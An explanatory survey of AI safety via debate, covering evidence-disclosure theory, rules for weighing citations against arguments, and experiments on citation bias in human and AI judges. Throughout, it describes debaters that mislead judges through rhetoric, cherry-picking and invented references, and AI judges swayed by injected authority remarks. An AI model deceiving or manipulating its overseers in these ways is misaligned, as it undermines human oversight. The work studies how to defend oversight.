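The experiment shows that a judge can do much better with evidence chosen by two opponents than with random evidence, even when one opponent is trying to mislead. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having an opponent, because it didn't include a comparison with a single adviser. Finding good evidence was also unusually easy, because the debaters had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) uses a similar game but aims for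 a more robust judge, and looks for the extra pixels that most reduce the judge's confidence in the correct digit.

Irving and colleagues also built a game for people, in which the judge decides whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. If Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob must offer another explanation, such as a blade of grass. Alice then points out that the area above and below it isn't green. The argument narrows until they disagree about the color of a single pixel, which one of them reveals. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult. Allowing words makes this game more powerful than the digit experiment, because each debater commits to an account of the whole picture, and one true pixel can refute that account.

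The judge also has to consider the two debaters' evidence together. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives a small example in which each case has two features and shares each of them with a different case that has the opposite answer, so one true feature never determines the answer. According to the paper, a judge who evaluates each feature separately can't get the error rate below one third, but a judge who sees a feature from each debater can always be right. If the features differ, only one case has both. If they are the same, the judge can infer the answer from the honest debater's choice between the two features, because the judge knows the rule behind that choice.

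### True facts and human judges

A debater can mislead people by how it presents the facts as well as by which facts it chooses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. In most versions, one side also used a rhetorical trick: anchoring the judge on an early piece of information, arguing fallaciously, using jargon or padding the argument. Each of 369 people read one debate and named a culprit.

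The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues gave the tricks to the right and wrong sides equally often, so the shift came from the tricks rather than from which side was right. The effects of individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. The study shows that rhetoric can mislead a judge even when the facts are true, but it doesn't measure how much an alert opponent would reduce the effect.

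Debate rules usually deal with false evidence more directly than with missing evidence. The instructions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* deduct points for unverified evidence and for citing the same source in every round. They reward debaters for exposing flaws in the other's argument, so it is up to the opponent to notice omissions. They also tell debaters that winning matters more than "absolute honesty". *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) warns that cherry-picking from the system's evidence collection can produce claims that are "factually referenced but misleading".

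A correct verdict doesn't rule out harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can ensure a correct verdict and accurate individual statements without controlling what else the judge learns from the transcript. For example, a debater could win an honest debate about one drug while choosing examples that leave the judge with a false impression of a competing drug.

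### Interested parties who can hide but not lie

Economists were studying this problem long before AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when a decision maker can get all the relevant facts from people who have a stake in the outcome and can provide verifiable information.

One interested party can be enough to bring out the evidence if the decision maker is well informed and suspicious. Suppose a regulator knows that a company ran ten trials, and the company submits results from only nine. The regulator assumes that the tenth went as badly as it could have, so the company gains nothing by hiding it. This works only if the regulator knows how many trials there were and what the company wants.

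If the decision maker lacks this knowledge or sophistication, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between parties is not enough in general, but can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A debate about whether a drug is harmful can meet this condition, because Alice wants the judge to know if the drug is safe, and Bob does if it isn't.

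The condition fails if the truth helps neither debater's case. If Alice must argue for one drug and Bob for another, neither has a reason to cite the trial showing that both are useless. This example applies the theorem to debate, and it suggests that debaters should be free to choose their answers, as in the 2018 proposal. By contrast, the instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* assign each debater one of two statements and forbid conceding.

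Milgrom and Roberts also assume all informed parties have the same information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study parties who each have their own evidence, or none, and may have to pay to disclose it. They find that adding a second party can leave the decision maker worse off, even if the two parties have opposing interests. For example, a company with fairly good evidence expects its rival's disclosures to move the decision maker closer to the truth anyway, so it has less reason to pay to disclose its own. The decision maker gains the rival's evidence but may lose more because the company discloses less.

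If hiding evidence costs money instead, such as through fines, the effect reverses and each party discloses more when the other is present. If disclosing and hiding are both free, the second party doesn't change what the first discloses. Kartik and colleagues don't discuss AI debate, but a training reward that penalizes long answers would resemble a charge for disclosing evidence, and a penalty for omissions that the opponent exposes would resemble a fine for hiding it.

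### When the judge can check only one fact

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider a single speaker who knows two facts and a listener who can check only one. In their example, a job applicant has worked for two employers, and a prospective employer has time to call only one. Suppose the applicant's performance in each job is scored as a random number between 0 and 1, and the prospective employer wants to hire the applicant only if the two scores add up to at least 1.

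If the employer ignores what the applicant says, calls the first reference and hires anyone with a score of at least 1/2, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. If the employer instead lets the applicant choose the reference and requires a score of at least 2/3, the decision is wrong only a sixth of the time, and no other rule does better. If the applicant chooses but the required score stays at 1/2, a direct calculation shows that the decision is again wrong a quarter of the time, because too many people have one good reference.

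The limit comes from Glazer and Rubinstein's *L-principle*. Suppose the employer wants only applicants who did well in both jobs. An applicant who did well only in the first job can pretend to have done well in both, and so can one who did well only in the second. Whichever reference the employer calls, one of these two passes the check. So under any rule, the probabilities of a wrong decision about these two applicants and about one who did well in both jobs add up to at least 1.

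With two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time, and the listener needs no randomness beyond a fair coin toss. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the check is always accurate, that the speaker always wants to be accepted and that the listener announces the rule in advance. The listener doesn't need to be forced to follow the rule, because the speaker has a best strategy that makes following it the listener's best choice too.

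An informed opponent would remove the remaining error. Alice states both scores, Bob says which one is false, and the employer calls that reference. If the true scores add up to less than 1, any pair that would get Alice hired contains a false score, and Bob can name it. This is a very small version of the 2023 transcript debate, and it works because Alice has to state both scores instead of choosing one to show.

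Sometimes there is too much evidence for either side to account for all of it. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite biases each submit four historical examples, and the politician checks all eight. Each economist could have found four genuine examples whichever pattern was more common, so confirming all eight doesn't help the politician determine which one was.

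The politician can still find out which economist had more examples to choose from. Suppose one economist has 32 examples and the other has eight, but the politician doesn't know which. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32, and only 70 ways to choose four from eight. The politician announces a random ranking of every set of four that either economist might submit, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. The economist with 32 examples then wins about 99.8 percent of the time. If the economists know each other's examples, a more complicated rule picks the one with 32 at least 99.99 percent of the time.

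This method works best when the evidence is lopsided. If the economists have 21 and 19 examples, the same calculation gives the better-supported side only a 61 percent chance of winning. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that determining whether a debate has a rule that always picks the right side is NP-complete. The ranking depends on the number of examples, not their quality, so a debater could gain an advantage by counting one trial that appeared in four papers as four examples.

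## How should a judge weigh cited evidence against argument?

Suppose Alice claims that caffeine improves exam results and cites nine trials. Bob replies, without citing anything, that the trials measured alertness rather than learning. No theorem about debate directly compares references with reasoning, but the protocols imply some rules for scoring them.

In the 2023 model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, looking up a source and drawing a conclusion from it are both steps of the same agreed procedure *M*. When Bob objects to a step, the judge can sometimes check it reliably, by recomputing a line of arithmetic or searching a text for a quotation. Other checks are noisier because a person has to decide whether an informal inference is reasonable or whether a source supports a claim. How reliably a step can be checked therefore matters more than whether it is a citation or an argument.

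| Rule for the judge | Status |
|---|---|
| If Bob objects to a step, check that step | Proved, if Bob is honest and can go through every step |
| If Bob can't find the flaw, check random steps, favoring those the conclusion depends on most | Proved, for arguments of limited sensitivity |
| Give a citation no bonus for being a citation | Inferred from how the model treats steps |
| If a citation fails its check, remove the claim it supports, with an allowance for checker error | Inferred (the published protocols are stricter) |
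| Count sources that copy one another once | Proved if they lead to the same oracle query, otherwise inferred |
| Hide the number and prestige of the references from the person judging the content | Only plausible |

### No bonus for citations

A judge may still have good reason to trust an unchallenged quotation more than an unchallenged inference. Suppose 5 percent of Alice's quotations and 5 percent of her inferences are false, and Bob never objects to a true one. If he catches 99 percent of false quotations, a quotation he doesn't challenge has about a 0.05 percent chance of being false. If he catches only half of false inferences, the chance for an unchallenged inference is about 2.6 percent.

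Bob can give the quotation this much trust because he can check it well, and a line of arithmetic that he can check equally well deserves the same trust. He can trust only that the sentence appears in the source, not that it supports Alice's claim.

### What a failed citation should cost

In the published protocols, Alice loses the whole debate, or at least that run of it, if the oracle contradicts her on the step in question. This gives her a strong incentive to be accurate, but it is a poor test of whether her conclusion is true. If she cites nine trials and each citation independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, there is a 37 percent chance that at least one is wrong. But if any five trials are enough to support her conclusion, it is still supported when one citation is wrong.

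To reach a verdict, the judge can instead discard the failed citation and apply the aggregator to the rest. A claim that needs all its citations then fails as soon as one does, while a claim that needs five out of nine still holds after four failures.

Alice could exploit this rule by padding her list. Suppose five of her nine citations are false. A judge who checks four at random finds about two false ones on average and removes them. That leaves seven, which seems more than enough even though only four are true. After the first failure, the judge should therefore keep checking until five citations have passed or five have failed.

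A failed check proves more when the checker rarely rejects good citations. Suppose again that 5 percent of citations are bad. If a text search catches every false quotation and wrongly rejects one genuine quotation in 1,000, about 98 percent of the quotations it rejects are false. If an automatic checker decides whether sources support claims and is wrong 20 percent of the time, only 17 percent of the citations it flags are bad. The judge can count a failed text search against Alice immediately, but should send a citation flagged by the second checker to a more reliable checker first.

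### Where to check

The judge should check whichever step Bob objects to. If Bob can't tell which step is false, he can choose one at random using Li and colleagues' sampling weights. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs any five of her nine trials, plus one argument that exam results are a fair measure of learning. The argument gets a weight of 1 and each trial gets 1/5, for a total of 2.8, so Bob should pick the argument about 36 percent of the time and each trial about 7 percent. The argument needs five times as much scrutiny as any one trial because the conclusion fails without it, and a judge who checks only the references would never examine it.

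### Five citations against nine

Alice could defend her claim about caffeine with a chain of five claims, each with its own citation: caffeine raises alertness, alertness lengthens study time, longer study improves memory, better memory improves recall under pressure, and better recall improves exam results. All five have to hold. Alternatively, she could cite nine trials that each measured exam results directly, where the parties have agreed that any five are enough.

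The chain has a fractional block sensitivity of 5, and the nine trials have a fractional block sensitivity of 9/5. A judge who checks four citations in the chain at random will find a single false one 80 percent of the time. If five of the nine trials are false, a judge who checks four at random will find at least one of the false ones 99.2 percent of the time.

The case based on nine trials is also much more likely to be right than the chain. If each citation independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, all five citations in the chain are right with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. The case based on nine trials fails only if at least five are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

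Now suppose that all nine papers report results from the same dataset, so they are either all right or all wrong, depending on whether the dataset is sound. The case then fails 5 percent of the time, about 1,500 times as often as before, and nine citations are worth no more than one. If the five links of the chain also depended on one dataset, the chain would fail 5 percent of the time too, so the nine papers would have no advantage over it.

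| How errors are related | Chain of five fails | Nine trials, any five enough, fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 0.003% |
| One shared origin | 5% | 5% |
| Worst possible pattern | 25% | 9% |

The last row follows from the definition of stability, which limits the failure rate to the sensitivity times the error rate of each citation. A judge who doesn't know where the sources came from can rely only on this row. The nine trials still do better than the chain in this row, but their limit is 9 percent rather than 3 in 100,000.

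Partial copying also makes failure much more likely. If the nine papers come from three datasets, with three papers each, the case fails 0.7 percent of the time, over 200 times as often as with independent papers. If five of the nine share a dataset and the other four are independent, it fails 5 percent of the time.

If several subclaims lead to the same oracle query, one check settles them all. Copied sources differ slightly, because "Does this page report a benefit?" is a new question for each page, even if all the pages repeat one press release. Counting copies only once is therefore an inference, though a natural one.

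To apply the rule, the judge has to know which sources are copies. The debate protocol could require Alice to state where each source got its data, and Bob could challenge her by citing a passage that shows two papers used the same participants. The judge should then check the shared origin, because confirming that nine pages contain the same sentence does not test whether the sentence is true.

### The case for argument

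These rules favor many parallel sources over one long chain of reasoning, but a mathematical proof is a long chain. If a proof has 100 steps and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole proof has a 37 percent chance of being right. Alice might do better by citing nine textbooks that state the theorem, but they probably all rely on the same proof, so a judge who counts copies of the same evidence only once still has to check it.

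A long chain of reasoning is weak only if its steps are unreliable or nobody can go through them all. For a 100-step proof to hold with probability 95 percent, each step has to be right about 99.95 percent of the time. Informal citations are seldom that reliable, but a proof checker can be. If Alice writes out every step and Bob can repeat them, the judge needs only one check under the 2023 protocol, however long the chain is. The judge shouldn't penalize such an argument for its length.

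A more serious objection is that debaters may avoid important points that are hard to cite. Alice can easily cite a source showing that a trial lasted eight weeks, but it is harder to find one on whether that was long enough, though the conclusion may depend on it. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports a similar pattern in people's votes on literature reviews, where the number of citations had "an almost decisive effect", especially when one review had many more than the other. Reviews that cited selectively and had other strengths often lost to reviews with more references. These findings come from observed votes rather than a controlled experiment.

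Removing the bonus for citations doesn't fully remove this incentive. Suppose Alice correctly predicts the result of a text search 99.9 percent of the time, but a rater's opinion about an inference only 90 percent of the time. If one disagreement with the oracle loses the run, she loses one in 1,000 runs that end at a quotation and one in ten that end at an inference. So she does better with arguments made mostly of quotations, even if the judge treats every step alike.

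The protocol for varying answers gives Alice less reason to avoid questions that divide the raters, because she can win a check on such a question if she forecasts the split correctly.

### Do people overrate references?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered, randomized experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on topics such as inflation, gun control and vaccines, and rated their trust on seven-point scales. Reference links accompanied the answers for 785 people, while a comparison group of 814 saw the answers without links. The links increased both trust and willingness to share the answers. It made no difference whether the references were valid or were broken, invalid or invented. When the questions were analyzed separately, the increase in trust was statistically significant for only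 three of the nine.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people are somewhat harder to fool. In the study, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw zero, one or five citations per answer, and the citations were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Citations increased trust, but five didn't increase it more than one did, and people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

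The two results are compatible if people notice irrelevant references but miss invented ones that look relevant, which are the kind a dishonest debater would use.

Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a citation to see its web address in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8 percent. When they did so and the citations were random, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the trust that a random citation added, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check.

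Real users also tended to favor answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who compared two AI systems' answers to questions they had asked. For about 800 conversations, a language model classified whether each citation supported the claim next to it. In the model of votes, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. With either coefficient, a one-unit advantage on the study's normalized scale corresponds to about a 57 percent chance of winning, up from 50 percent. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

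The presence of references may matter more than their number. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the number of citations no longer had a significant effect on votes when both answers cited at least one news source. The political leaning and quality of the news sources had no significant effect either.

Researchers seem to judge references more carefully. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compared answers to scientific questions, supporting citations helped an answer (a coefficient of 0.155), while irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers. After controlling for the length and content of the answers, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of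 winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

Hou and colleagues also studied 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level expertise. Mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 10.1 points. In both datasets, the annotators could open the sources. The contrast with ordinary users suggests that expertise and access to sources reduce the bias, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

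### Do AI judges overrate them?

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four open-weight AI models, which couldn't open the sources. On the researchers' questions, a more varied set of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, about three to four times the effect on people. On the smaller dataset, the models did not clearly penalize mismatches between the text and the reference list.

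They then altered the reference list of one answer in each pair but not its text. Scrambled titles or wrong years lowered the models' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title pointed to another source, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the four models. Yet swapped addresses are a more serious problem for a judge who wants to check the sources. The models also penalized wrong past years more than impossible future ones, which suggests that they weren't reasoning about whether a reference could exist.

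Adding a citation to a true claim can make AI models more likely to judge it incorrectly. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims with real, invented or no citations, using a benchmark of 220,564 prompts. Invented citations increased every model's error rate on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points, including 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20 for GPT 5.4 mini. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

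When the claims were false, invented citations reduced the errors of three models by roughly 7 to 14 points, increased those of three others by up to 5, and had almost no effect on the seventh. Some models apparently become more suspicious of any claim with a citation, whether or not the claim is true. The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference. The exact figures may not carry over to current systems, because several of the tested models were small and an 8-billion-parameter model scored the answers, although it was given the correct labels.

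Results on legal questions are mixed. Khurana and colleagues found that citations affected legal claims less than claims in other fields. But *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that legal AI models struggle to tell useful citations from misleading ones, and that larger models do worse. Medical models, by contrast, reliably benefited from verified sources.

Asking an AI judge for its reasons may not reveal the bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored answers labeled human-written over those labeled as written by a language model, and favored both over answers labeled as coming from an unknown source. They also favored answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950. Neither model gave the labels as a reason in its written justifications.

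Giving the judge tools to investigate doesn't solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested four AI agents as judges on five datasets and added a remark that appealed to an authority or an earlier verdict. Even a hedged remark that claimed no authority reversed about 10 percent of correct verdicts. The strongest judges tended to put in more effort but still defer to the remark. Warnings written for this attack helped, but a developer who didn't know which attack to expect would probably do worse.

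None of these experiments was a debate, so no opponent pointed out the bad references. Bob might correct much of the bias, but he might also learn to add bad references himself. Training can turn even a small bias in the judge into a habit in the debaters, because both have a reason to add irrelevant citations if doing so raises a debater's chance of winning from 50 to 57 percent.

A program could first check that each source exists and contains the quoted passage. The judge would then see only the passage, enough context to understand it, and the claim it is supposed to support, without the number of references, the journal's name or the authors' titles. If a study's methods or its authors' conflicts of interest matter, Bob can raise them as separate claims. Developers could test this design by running the same debates with the references visible and hidden, and with some of them invented.
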